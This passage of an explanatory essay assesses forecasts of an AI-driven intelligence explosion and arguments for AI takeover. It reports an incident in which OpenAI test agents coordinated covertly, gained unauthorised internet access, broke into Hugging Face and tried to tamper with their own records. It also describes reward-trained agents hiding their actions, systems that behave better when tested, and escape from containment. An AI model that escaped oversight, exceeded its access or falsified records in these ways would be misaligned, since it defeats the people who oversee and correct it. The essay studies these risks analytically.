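The larger workforce can also solve some problems that were out of reach before. If one researcher has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, provided someone can recognise the right answer. But if one researcher's chance is one in a million, a hundred attempts raise it only to about one in ten thousand. Copies share blind spots, so their attempts would help less than independent ones. A million copies could hold a hundred times as many conversations as 10,000 copies, but each conversation would be no more persuasive.

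Now suppose the hundredfold gain is in training. The company could use the same chips to train a model as though it had a hundred times the compute, which is about two years of progress at the recent pace. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would add about 30 points. That is nearly twice the 16-point difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and the higher-scoring Claude Opus 4.8.

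The better model would probably also speed up research more. Davidson and Houlden judge that each doubling of training efficiency is worth as much as quadrupling the number of researchers, because the new model is more capable and costs somewhat less to run for a given level of ability. On that basis, a hundredfold gain is worth 10,000 times as many researchers, and software progress becomes about 16 times as fast instead of four times. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research productivity rises 9% per index point, which would compound to a similar figure, about 13-fold, if that rate held over 30 points.

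Ord's lower bound therefore applies fully only to models that leave out improvements in ability. Davidson and Houlden include them by converting better researchers into an equivalent number of copies. Their forecast depends heavily on this conversion, which they base on small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the same adjustments would give a median r of 0.6 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow down from the start.

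A real explosion would probably bring both more and better researchers. Davidson and Houlden use AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of the effects of a millionfold increase in effective compute, or about six years of progress. On that estimate, a company that started with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, thinking 30 times as fast as people, would end up with 30 million thinking 120 times as fast. The gap in ability between each system and a top expert would be roughly three times the gap between that expert and a typical researcher at a leading AI company. The estimate is rough, but it suggests how several years of progress could produce superhuman ability in AI research.

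### Which abilities would improve?

Systems that are superhuman at AI research might not be superhuman at everything else. Davidson and Houlden represent capability by a single number that measures ability at AI research. They also assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI systems as much as it has in the past.

Ord argues that other abilities might not keep up, because much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Where no such check exists, performance might level off, however efficient the software becomes. He argues that even unlimited effective compute might not make a system better than people at every kind of intellectual work. AI systems could therefore become better at research than the growth law predicts, but worse at other things.

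Cunningham and colleagues model the same possibility with a feedback loop that requires only narrow capabilities. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, software progress must speed up faster than its effect on them weakens. Suppose that each doubling of the software level makes software improve 15% faster, but a given percentage improvement adds 19% less to broad capabilities than before. Software progress accelerates, while broad capabilities grow about 7% more slowly after each doubling.

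The abilities in takeover arguments differ in how easily a computer can check them. Hacking is close to AI research in how easy it is to check, because an attack on a test system either works or fails, and a developer can run thousands of these tests at once. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a November 2026 page of benchmark results, reports a score of 76.3% for Claude Mythos 5.2 on one cybersecurity test, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Persuasion is harder to practise, since the real test is whether people change their minds and act differently. The results of a long-term plan may take months to appear. Some inventions, such as a new algorithm, might need only an afternoon of testing, but a new drug has to work in patients.

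Fields such as biology also need data that nobody has collected yet. If a laboratory has to grow cells for two weeks to see the effect of a change, it can complete 26 successive rounds of experiments in a year, however many AI researchers it has. Better AI could get more out of each round by choosing more informative experiments, running more in parallel or simulating some steps, but it would still need measurements to find out where its simulations were wrong. Parts of biology that are mostly computational could move much faster than the rest. Cunningham and colleagues expect similarly uneven progress in other sciences, with breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry but slow progress in messier fields.

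It is hard to say how long a shortage of data would last. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study arguing that most algorithmic progress makes better use of existing data, and an essay arguing that most of it comes from better data. They think that filtering pretraining text probably gives a one-time boost, but that AI systems might help design new training tasks. A narrow system might also discover how to learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use, which could quickly make its progress broad.

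Human learning shows that a more data-efficient method is possible. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person takes in about a billion data points in 30 years, far fewer than a leading language model does in training. An AI system that learned as efficiently as a person could pick up an unfamiliar field from much less data, but it would still have to wait for the results of new experiments.

### Evidence from freelance work

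*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence on breadth. It tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in 23 categories, including architecture, game development, video production and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Each agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

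In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI submissions and missing parts in 36%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In November 2026, Anthropic reported an automation rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

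Models' large improvement on the index is evidence against the view that AI progress is confined to work a computer can check. Many of the projects involve design, images or sound, whose quality is hard to judge automatically. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index's July results, notes that automated judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold.

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a post by the Center for AI Safety, which co-developed the index, announced that the newest models could do substantially more of this work than earlier ones. But the testing setup changed along with the models. According to 新智元, the July tests used a second AI agent that checked the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. Claude Fable 5, which scored 16.1%, had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.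 The scores don't show how much of the rise came from better models and how much from better working methods and larger budgets.

A moderate improvement in reliability can produce a large jump in the automation rate, so the sixteenfold rise from October 2025 to November 2026 also doesn't mean that AI systems became sixteen times as capable. Suppose a project has 20 steps and an agent has to get every one right. An agent that succeeds at 83% of individual steps completes about 2.5% of projects, while one that succeeds at 96% completes about 44%.

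The index also cannot isolate the effect of software, because between the two dates developers had more compute, more data and thousands of human researchers. The rise shows that AI development as a whole has improved a wide range of abilities, but a company that improved only its software on fixed hardware might see a narrower gain.

The index also leaves out several abilities that matter most to takeover arguments. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see whether the result succeeds, so the score hardly reflects persuasion, leadership or long-term planning. The automation rate also stops at 100%, when AI work is at least as good as the professional's on every project, so it can't measure how far a system exceeds people.

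A model that does well at one kind of office work may not do as well at another. Fable 5.2's automation rate is almost twice that of Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 has a slightly higher rating in head-to-head comparisons on AA-Briefcase, another knowledge-work test in Anthropic's results. A model that matches professionals on two-fifths of freelance projects can also fall short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff, as Hong found.

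## Which forecasts model the feedback loop, and what do their results rest on?

Most takeover arguments describe the feedback loop in words, but a few forecasters have simulated it. Their dates and probabilities depend on a handful of inputs, some based on data and others on guesses about systems that nobody has built yet.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Several later forecasts build on *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report that Tom Davidson wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson wanted to know how much time would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. His central quantity is effective compute:

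effective compute in the largest training run = software level × computations per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess is that training AI that can do every cognitive task requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do a fifth of them. The transition between the two therefore lasts as long as it takes effective compute to grow 10,000-fold.

Automation speeds up this growth. If AI does a share x of the research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so research output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1−x). Even with unlimited AI workers, it rises by at most the cube of that factor, because the remaining human tasks limit it. This upper limit depends on the value of ρ in the CES formula, which Davidson sets to −0.5. Automating half the tasks therefore makes research two to eight times as productive. The resulting software and chips can then be used to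 train AI that does more of the tasks.

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, human investment alone takes about 12 years to close the gap, and automation cuts this to five. He then ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges he found plausible. The median was about three years, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

The 10,000-fold gap has weak support. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which suggests a gap of about 100,000-fold. Data on brain size and IQ, which he admits to extrapolating "heroically", suggest about 100-fold. He considers anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold plausible. In a simplified calculation without automation, a 10,000-fold gap takes eight years to close, but a 100-fold gap takes only two or three. The total compute needed for AI that can do everything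 is the only input that affects the result more, and it is also highly uncertain. Davidson did fit the returns to research to historical data, though he calls his estimate of software spending shaky.

Spending and hardware also grow throughout the period covered by the three-year result, so it does not describe a software intelligence explosion. Davidson argued separately that the next stage, from AI that matches human professionals to superintelligence, would take less than a year. He expected AI labour to multiply research effort more than tenfold, so that the first doubling of the software level would take a month or less. Takeover arguments depend on this second claim, which is based on less modelling than the first.

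Davidson also believed that AI able to replace all human cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity if it wanted to. This is his judgement, not a result of the simulation. He lists superhuman persuasion and the consequences of misalignment among the things the model cannot predict.

### The takeoff forecast behind AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, modelled the later stage in detail as a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. They assume that a company has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and that its training compute then stays fixed. They estimate the time between four milestones:

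- A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best engineer, but 30 times as fast. The company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all the work in AI research.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is further ahead of the company's best researcher than that person is of the median one. On a logarithmic scale, the gap is twice as large.
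- An artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how many years human researchers would need to cross each gap without AI help, then divide that number by the speed-up from AI. The speed-up rises smoothly from its value at one milestone to its value at the next.

| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Years to the next milestone with human labour only | Median date in the model | Date in the scenario |
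|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 | December 2027 |

For example, 19 years of human research would take about nine months at a constant speed-up of 25, but it takes less than four months because the speed-up rises to 250 along the way. The forecast depends heavily on the speed-up increasing. If it stayed at 5, the 118 years of human research in the table would take almost 24 years.

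The fivefold speed-up comes from a list of ways very fast coding could save time and compute. For instance, a company could give all its chips to its most urgent project, because the chips would no longer sit idle while people wrote code. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that this would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. They guessed similar ranges for the other items, multiplied them to get 5.8, and settled on 5. The same method gave a speed-up of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. They decided this felt too high and turned to surveys.

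Kokotajlo and Lifland started one of their survey-based calculations with researchers who work 30 times as fast and so have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thinking. They estimated that this shortage would cut the speed-up from thirtyfold to about sevenfold. They based the estimate on an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose answers they adjusted for the greater compute needs of leading AI companies. They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best. They cut the result by about half because copies share blind spots, which left an overall speed-up of 26-fold.

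The other calculation starts with the roughly fivefold speed-up that Forethought's five interviewees expected. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled it, because software supplies only about half of AI progress, and multiplied the result by the same 2.5 to get 24. The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker support for 25 than it looks, because both calculations use the factor of 2.5, which comes from the guesses of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

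The next jump, from 25 to 250, is based on guesses by the same eight people. Their median guess was that a company with only its best researchers would progress 3.25 times as fast as one with only median researchers, through better choices of experiments alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland applied this factor twice, which extends a guess about differences between people to abilities that no person has.

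The 19 years of human research also come from a guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the first automated researcher of median ability will be the product of about ten years of research at the 2025 rate. They guess that human researchers would need five more years to raise it to the level of the best human, so total research would grow by half, from 10 years to 15. The next gap is twice as large on their scale, so total research has to grow by half twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which takes another 19 years.

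If the five-year guess were ten years instead, the same formula would give 60 years for this gap. With the speed-ups unchanged, the time from the superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence would rise from about five months to almost two years. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a range of one to 25 years for the guess.

The full forecast's 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Four professional forecasters whom Kokotajlo and Lifland consulted expected somewhat slower progress, with about half a year for the first gap and a year for the second.

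*AI 2027* describes a misaligned superintelligence by the end of 2027, but its takeoff forecast doesn't model an AI system's goals or whether people could stop it. The forecast does cover the spread from AI research to other abilities, but only through another guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect many skills to transfer, so they assume that becoming superhuman at everything else requires a jump only half as large as the previous one.

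### Criticism of the dates

The March 2027 starting date comes from a separate model, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*. One version extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete. Much of the dispute has been over whether each doubling of this length will take less time than the last, because the answer can move the forecast by years. Lifland revised the model in May 2025 after feedback, and his expected dates became moderately later.

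The AI Futures Project conceded more flaws in December 2025, when it replaced both AI 2027 models with the one described in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The old timelines model had mistakenly left out diminishing returns, which amounts to setting β to 0 in the growth law. As a result, if AI permanently doubled research productivity, the growth rate of software would also double permanently. A programming error had also exaggerated how much AI would help before the superhuman coder arrived, and the model had ignored experiment compute.

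With median inputs, the new model's forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of this roughly five-year delay came from the smaller effect of automation before that milestone. Experiment compute, slower growth in staff and hardware, and other changes to the inputs each added about a year.

These errors do not directly affect the takeoff forecast, which takes the starting date as given. Someone could move the superhuman coder's arrival to 2031 and still expect superintelligence a year later. But the new model links the starting date to the speed of takeoff. The feedback loop is stronger than the one in AI 2027 in 35% of the simulations where the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, compared with 17% of all simulations. Evidence for later dates is therefore also some evidence for a slower takeoff.

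### Criticism of the speed

Epoch AI has argued that r for AI research is probably close to 1 or lower after allowing for experiment compute and data. Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumptions imply an r of about 4. They defend the higher figure by distinguishing two ways to measure software progress. Most estimates of r measure how much less compute new methods need to match an old result. Researchers could also measure how much more compute old methods would need to match a new result, which could be an enormous amount. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who would not play as well as the best programs even after billions of years of study.

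This is a good reason to think ordinary estimates miss something, but it does not support 4 in particular. Measurements of the second kind can also exaggerate progress. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, for example, the older LSTM design fell further behind as compute grew, even though no new ideas had been introduced.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, makes a simpler case against a compute bottleneck in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He points out that smarter researchers can use compute more efficiently and that better algorithms account for about half of the growth in AI's effective scale since 2020. But those algorithmic gains, too, came during years of rapid hardware growth.

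Other critics have cited Amdahl's law, which limits how much automating part of a task can speed up the whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can also make the slow part more valuable. Suppose that running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI cannot speed this up. If AI picks experiments that are each three times as informative, progress can still more than double. The reply is correct, but it makes the forecast depend even more on how good AI systems become at choosing experiments.

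The time needed to train new models is a harder problem for the scenario. In AI 2027, the step from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence takes about a month, less time than a large training run can take today. Ord counts the forecast among recent models of the feedback loop and argues that this literature neglects the length of each round. Kokotajlo and Lifland had noted that systems in the scenario mostly continue training rather than restart from scratch. In mid-2026, however, the AI Futures Project added training runs to its new model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

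### The AI Futures Model

The new model separates coding from research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results. Research progress depends on both, and on experiment compute. Once AI systems do all the coding, further gains in coding matter less and less because experiment compute is scarce. Any lasting acceleration on fixed hardware must then come mainly from better taste, which yields more progress from each experiment.

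The AI Futures Project calls the strongest version of this loop a "taste-only singularity". In it, AI systems do all the research, and improvements in taste alone make each doubling of the research speed-up arrive sooner than the last. Three inputs determine whether it happens:

- how much more value the best researchers get from an experiment than median ones do
- how quickly AI systems' taste improves as effective compute grows
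- how quickly new ideas become harder to find

With median inputs, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before, though doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. In AI 2027, each doubling took only about 70% as long as the one before. The project's formula for comparing its models gives an r between 1.6 and 2.8 for the AI 2027 forecast, depending on the stage, and about 0.8 for the new median.

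The same authors therefore went from predicting acceleration to predicting a slowdown in eight months. They attribute most of the change to the second input, the rate at which research taste improves. AI 2027 had only an implicit value for this rate. For the new model, they estimated it from how quickly AI systems had passed through the range of human ability on various other measures. This estimate uses some data, but it assumes that research taste will improve in a similar way. The project states that only some of the model's inputs have an empirical basis and the rest are intuitive guesses.

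The full model also includes hardware growth, so a slowing taste loop does not rule out a fast takeoff. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows within a year of full coding automation and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these figures to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip research, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo trusts the model less for takeoff speed than for dates. He thinks disputes about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about particular input values.

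The 2026 revisions mostly changed dates. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length needed for full automation from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

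In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project began to base its dates mainly on how much AI speeds up coding. A simple version of the method assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 at full automation. The speed-up minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

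The starting value is uncertain. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. If everything else stays the same, raising the starting value from 1.2 to 4 shortens the forecast from 33 months to 13. Extrapolating task lengths or AI companies' revenue leads to similar dates for full coding automation, which the project's members find somewhat encouraging. But they also chose inputs for those methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

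Adding training runs to the forecasts slowed the predicted takeoff, but an unpublished test of research taste by P-Zero Research led Lifland to assume faster improvement.

The project also compares real events with AI 2027 and estimates that progress has gone 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. This is evidence about the scenario's dates but provides little evidence about takeoff speed, because even in the scenario the rapid gains do not start until 2027.

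In the AI Futures Project's newer scenario, *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act to delay it. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't predict what will happen if governments or companies slow it down. As in *AI 2027*, the link from research ability to general ability is very rough, and the loss of control is in the story but isn't modeled.

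### From estimated returns to loss of control

Chan and colleagues start from estimates of r instead of ability milestones. Their 17-month calculation takes its numbers from data, but it assumes full automation and ample compute.

Chan and colleagues' argument that humans could lose control of AI is verbal rather than mathematical, and it starts from people's shrinking part in the research. Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Using AI systems to oversee other AI systems is not yet reliable, and developers have found recent models harder to oversee. A misaligned system could therefore escape the environment meant to contain it. Chan and colleagues warn that superintelligent systems might then escape human control irreversibly and marginalise humanity.

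They cite an incident at OpenAI as evidence that escape is possible. The company had given about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

This incident is evidence about how AI agents behave and how well companies contain them. It would be worrying even if progress never accelerated. The growth calculation adds a reason to think that far more capable agents could arrive before anyone fixes such problems, but it doesn't measure oversight or estimate the probability of losing control.

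The 370-fold rise in the 17-month example also does not show whether the resulting systems would be superhuman at hacking, strategy or anything else that matters to the risk argument. Chan and colleagues call it frustrating that nobody knows how a single measure should combine greater efficiency with new capabilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland's milestones do describe abilities that matter to the story, but the distances between the milestones are guesses.

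Chan and colleagues treat an explosion as a possibility to prepare for, and they accept that productivity gains so far are too small to start one. They also consider milder outcomes, in which AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so generally, and might speed up safety research as well. Their estimates of r are enough to justify preparing for an explosion, but not predicting that one will happen or that people will lose control.

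### How the arguments compare

Putting chosen values into a model lets readers see what a forecast assumes, but it doesn't make those assumptions more likely to be true. Good's readers could not tell how large or how frequent the improvements had to be. Readers of the AI 2027 forecast can change its 25-fold speed-up to 10-fold and see how the dates change, which makes disagreements easier to locate. When a forecaster runs thousands of simulations with inputs from ranges that the forecaster chose, the resulting percentages describe the forecaster's uncertainty, not how often intelligence explosions would happen.

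The table sorts the arguments by the kind of support they give for a fast feedback loop. Several models combine data with judgement, so the table classes each one by the source of its most important input. A model in the last class can still be unreliable, because it may use a well-estimated value but leave out a bottleneck.

| Class | Work | Input on which the conclusion most depends |
|---|---|---|
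| Asserted | Good | Each machine designs a sufficiently better one, soon enough |
| Argued in words | Chalmers | Gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design AI |
| Argued in words | Yudkowsky (2013) | The evolution of human brains is a guide to the returns on AI research |
| Argued in words | Bostrom | Further improvement does not become much harder |
| Argued in words | Aschenbrenner | Automated researchers use experiment compute about ten times as effectively |
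| Modelled with chosen values | Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy | The compute needed for AI that can do every cognitive task, and how much less is enough for a fifth of them |
| Modelled with chosen values | Kokotajlo and Lifland | The rise in the research speed-up from 5 to 2,000 |
| Modelled with chosen values | Davidson and Houlden | r, after large adjustments by judgement, and the initial speed-up |
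| Modelled with chosen values | AI Futures Model (AI Futures Project) | How quickly AI systems' research taste improves |
| Modelled with values estimated from data | Chan and colleagues | r, if compute and data do not run short |

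## Do takeover arguments need a fast feedback loop?

Someone can reject every argument for a fast feedback loop and still think that AI might take over. Several prominent arguments for takeover assume only that AI systems will eventually become very capable, whether or not progress accelerates. Others depend on rapid progress and are much weaker without it.

### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

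*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI system that plans ahead and whose goals conflict with people's would therefore have a reason to gain and keep power over them. Carlsmith turns this worry into six premises about the years up to 2070, each assuming the earlier ones are true. He put the chance that all six are true at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

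None of the premises mentions speed, but slower progress would still affect some of them:

| Premise | What slower progress would change |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans and understand their strategic situation | The date, which might fall after 2070 |
| People have strong incentives to build and use such systems | Little |
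| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | Researchers have more time to find solutions |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, on the order of a trillion dollars | Developers can test each generation for longer |
| This ends in the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | People have more time to notice failures and correct them |
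| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | Nothing |

The overall probability is the product of the six individual probabilities. If slower progress halved the chance that power-seeking ends in permanent disempowerment, the overall probability would also halve, for example from 10% to 5%.

Carlsmith deliberately leaves speed out of his argument. He notes that people often conflate several ideas about the "takeoff" to much riskier AI. It could be fast, break with past trends, leave one developer far ahead, or come from a feedback loop, and any of these could happen without the others. For instance, rival companies might all advance quickly side by side because they had all bought more chips. Carlsmith thinks these features can make an important difference, but that serious risk can arise without any of them.

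The temptation to use risky systems doesn't depend on a feedback loop either. Carlsmith compares these systems to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are much cleverer than people. In the laboratory, the chimps design vaccines and military strategies in return for food and entertainment, but they would seize power if that brought them more of both. During a pandemic, or once a rival started using the chimps, even people who understood the danger would find it hard not to use them.

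### Would slow progress give enough warning?

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice a serious problem well before it becomes catastrophic. Carlsmith partly agrees, because weaker systems are easier to correct and more likely to misbehave where someone will catch them. A laboratory that saw an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet could shut it down, but one that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be hard to remove. The more time passes between such "warning shots" and the arrival of highly capable systems, the more researchers and governments can learn from them.

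But Carlsmith gives three reasons not to count on this:

- Noticing a problem doesn't solve it. Developers who penalise a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies they can detect.
- More capable systems can better predict what people will catch. They may therefore misbehave less often in tests, and developers could mistake this for a solution.
- Some developers may continue anyway, because they think the risk is small or the reward is worth it. Their more cautious competitors then come under pressure to follow.

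He compares the situation to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse.

The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and tried to tamper with the records, was a warning shot of this kind. It supports Garfinkel's expectation that trouble will appear early, but not the hope that people will respond well enough.

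*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that slow progress is safer overall. But if many developers reach high capabilities over several years, a safe AI system may have to compete with misaligned ones already in use. In a fast takeoff, the first developer might be able to stop anyone else from building a dangerous system, if its own system was safe.

### Losing control gradually

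Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, has long argued that a takeoff can be both gradual and dangerous. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he reasoned that someone will usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before the full version. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI system would already transform the world, so the world would no longer look like the present when superintelligence arrived.

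Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be very fast. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% in recent decades. He also gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. In his essay, he therefore argues that danger doesn't require a sudden jump, and his argument is compatible with a feedback loop that builds up over several years.

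In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described two ways of losing control that don't require progress to accelerate. In the first, people train AI systems to improve whatever they can measure. For example, a police force might reduce reported crimes instead of actual crimes. As AI systems take over more decisions, people gradually lose the ability to see what is going wrong and correct it. In the second, training happens to produce systems that seek influence. They behave well as long as good behaviour brings them more influence. Then a war or some other crisis causes many of them to fail at once, and people can't regain control.

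*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system sought power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. That dependence weakens as AI replaces people in more roles. For example, a government that raised most of its revenue from automated industry would have less reason to listen to its citizens. It's debatable whether this loss of control would count as a takeover, since nobody would have seized control.

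All of these outcomes require AI systems that can do much of the work people do now. If human researchers needed 30 years to build such systems, a slow loop would delay the danger without removing it. The delay would give laws and institutions time to adapt, but people might find a slow loss of control harder to resist because no single step would look like an emergency.

### Does Christiano's 2026 warning rely on the loop?

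Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff, but he now thinks that people could lose control of AI very soon. Christiano, who joined the board of the nonprofit that governs OpenAI in September 2026, estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three in *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* (2026).

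He used stronger language in November, when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and that people would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the US military. If AI development continues as fast as possible, he considers such a takeover "something like a coin flip". He told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

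His September statement gives two reasons for the danger. One is that companies use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to maximize reward. This could lead agents to pursue goals that were correlated with reward during training, undermine human control and hide what they are doing. He thinks recent incidents show that this is more than theoretical. This reason doesn't depend on progress accelerating.

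The other reason is the feedback loop, which Christiano thinks might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and compute bottlenecks once AI does all the research. Six months of automated research could then produce more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer. He expects this to make alignment technically harder and the consequences of failure much worse.

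Christiano's warning about the next year relies heavily on the feedback loop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that the automation of AI development is his main worry for the very short term. Christiano told Patel that the chance of superintelligence within a year is about one in three if developers don't slow down, and that the risk of takeover at full speed is well above 10%. If takeover that soon requires superintelligence, these figures imply a takeover risk of more than 30% if superintelligence arrives.

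The three-year warning may depend less on the loop, since agents trained to maximise reward could become dangerous even at a slower pace. But Christiano's totals combine the chance of an explosion with the chance of losing control, so we can't tell from them how much risk would remain without an explosion. The totals are also judgements. He calls the evidence about the loop very uncertain and says his September figures don't come from a precise model.

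### When one project pulls far ahead

Speed matters most to arguments in which one project leaves everyone else behind. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders of past coups needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this check. The danger could come from AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, or a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful systems. An army of loyal machines could be dangerous even if AI progress were slow. Exclusive access matters much more when progress is fast, because when progress is slow, rivals soon have systems almost as good.

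Chan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to states. Checks on power work only while no one can think and act far more effectively than everyone else. An intelligence explosion might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who fear this could take or threaten pre-emptive action.

A simple calculation shows how a modest lead can grow. Suppose that a rival is six months behind the leader at today's pace, and that the leader then starts to progress ten times faster. The gap depends on how the rival responds:

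| What the rival does | Gap after six months, in years of progress at today's pace | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at today's pace | 5 | 9.5 |
| Becomes ten times faster six months after the leader does | 5 | 5 |
| Becomes ten times faster at the same time as the leader | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the rival follows the same path six months later, it stays five years of progress behind. If both speed up at once, the gap remains half a year of progress, which the rival can cover in 18 days. At twice today's pace, a six-month delay would amount to one year of progress. The large lead therefore requires a fast leader and a rival that can't speed up as early.

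Rivals might catch up by building their own automated researchers or by learning the leader's methods. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. However, companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so the true gap may be larger.

A rival could also steal the leader's model, and Christiano fears that China could do this in the middle of an intelligence explosion. The theft would prevent one company from dominating, but according to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks it would also leave American companies unable to slow down if their models started to go wrong. A smaller lead can therefore reduce the risk that a few people seize power while making it harder to keep AI systems under control. Christiano wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets.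 *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him on companies' work on algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now."

### When safety research runs out of time

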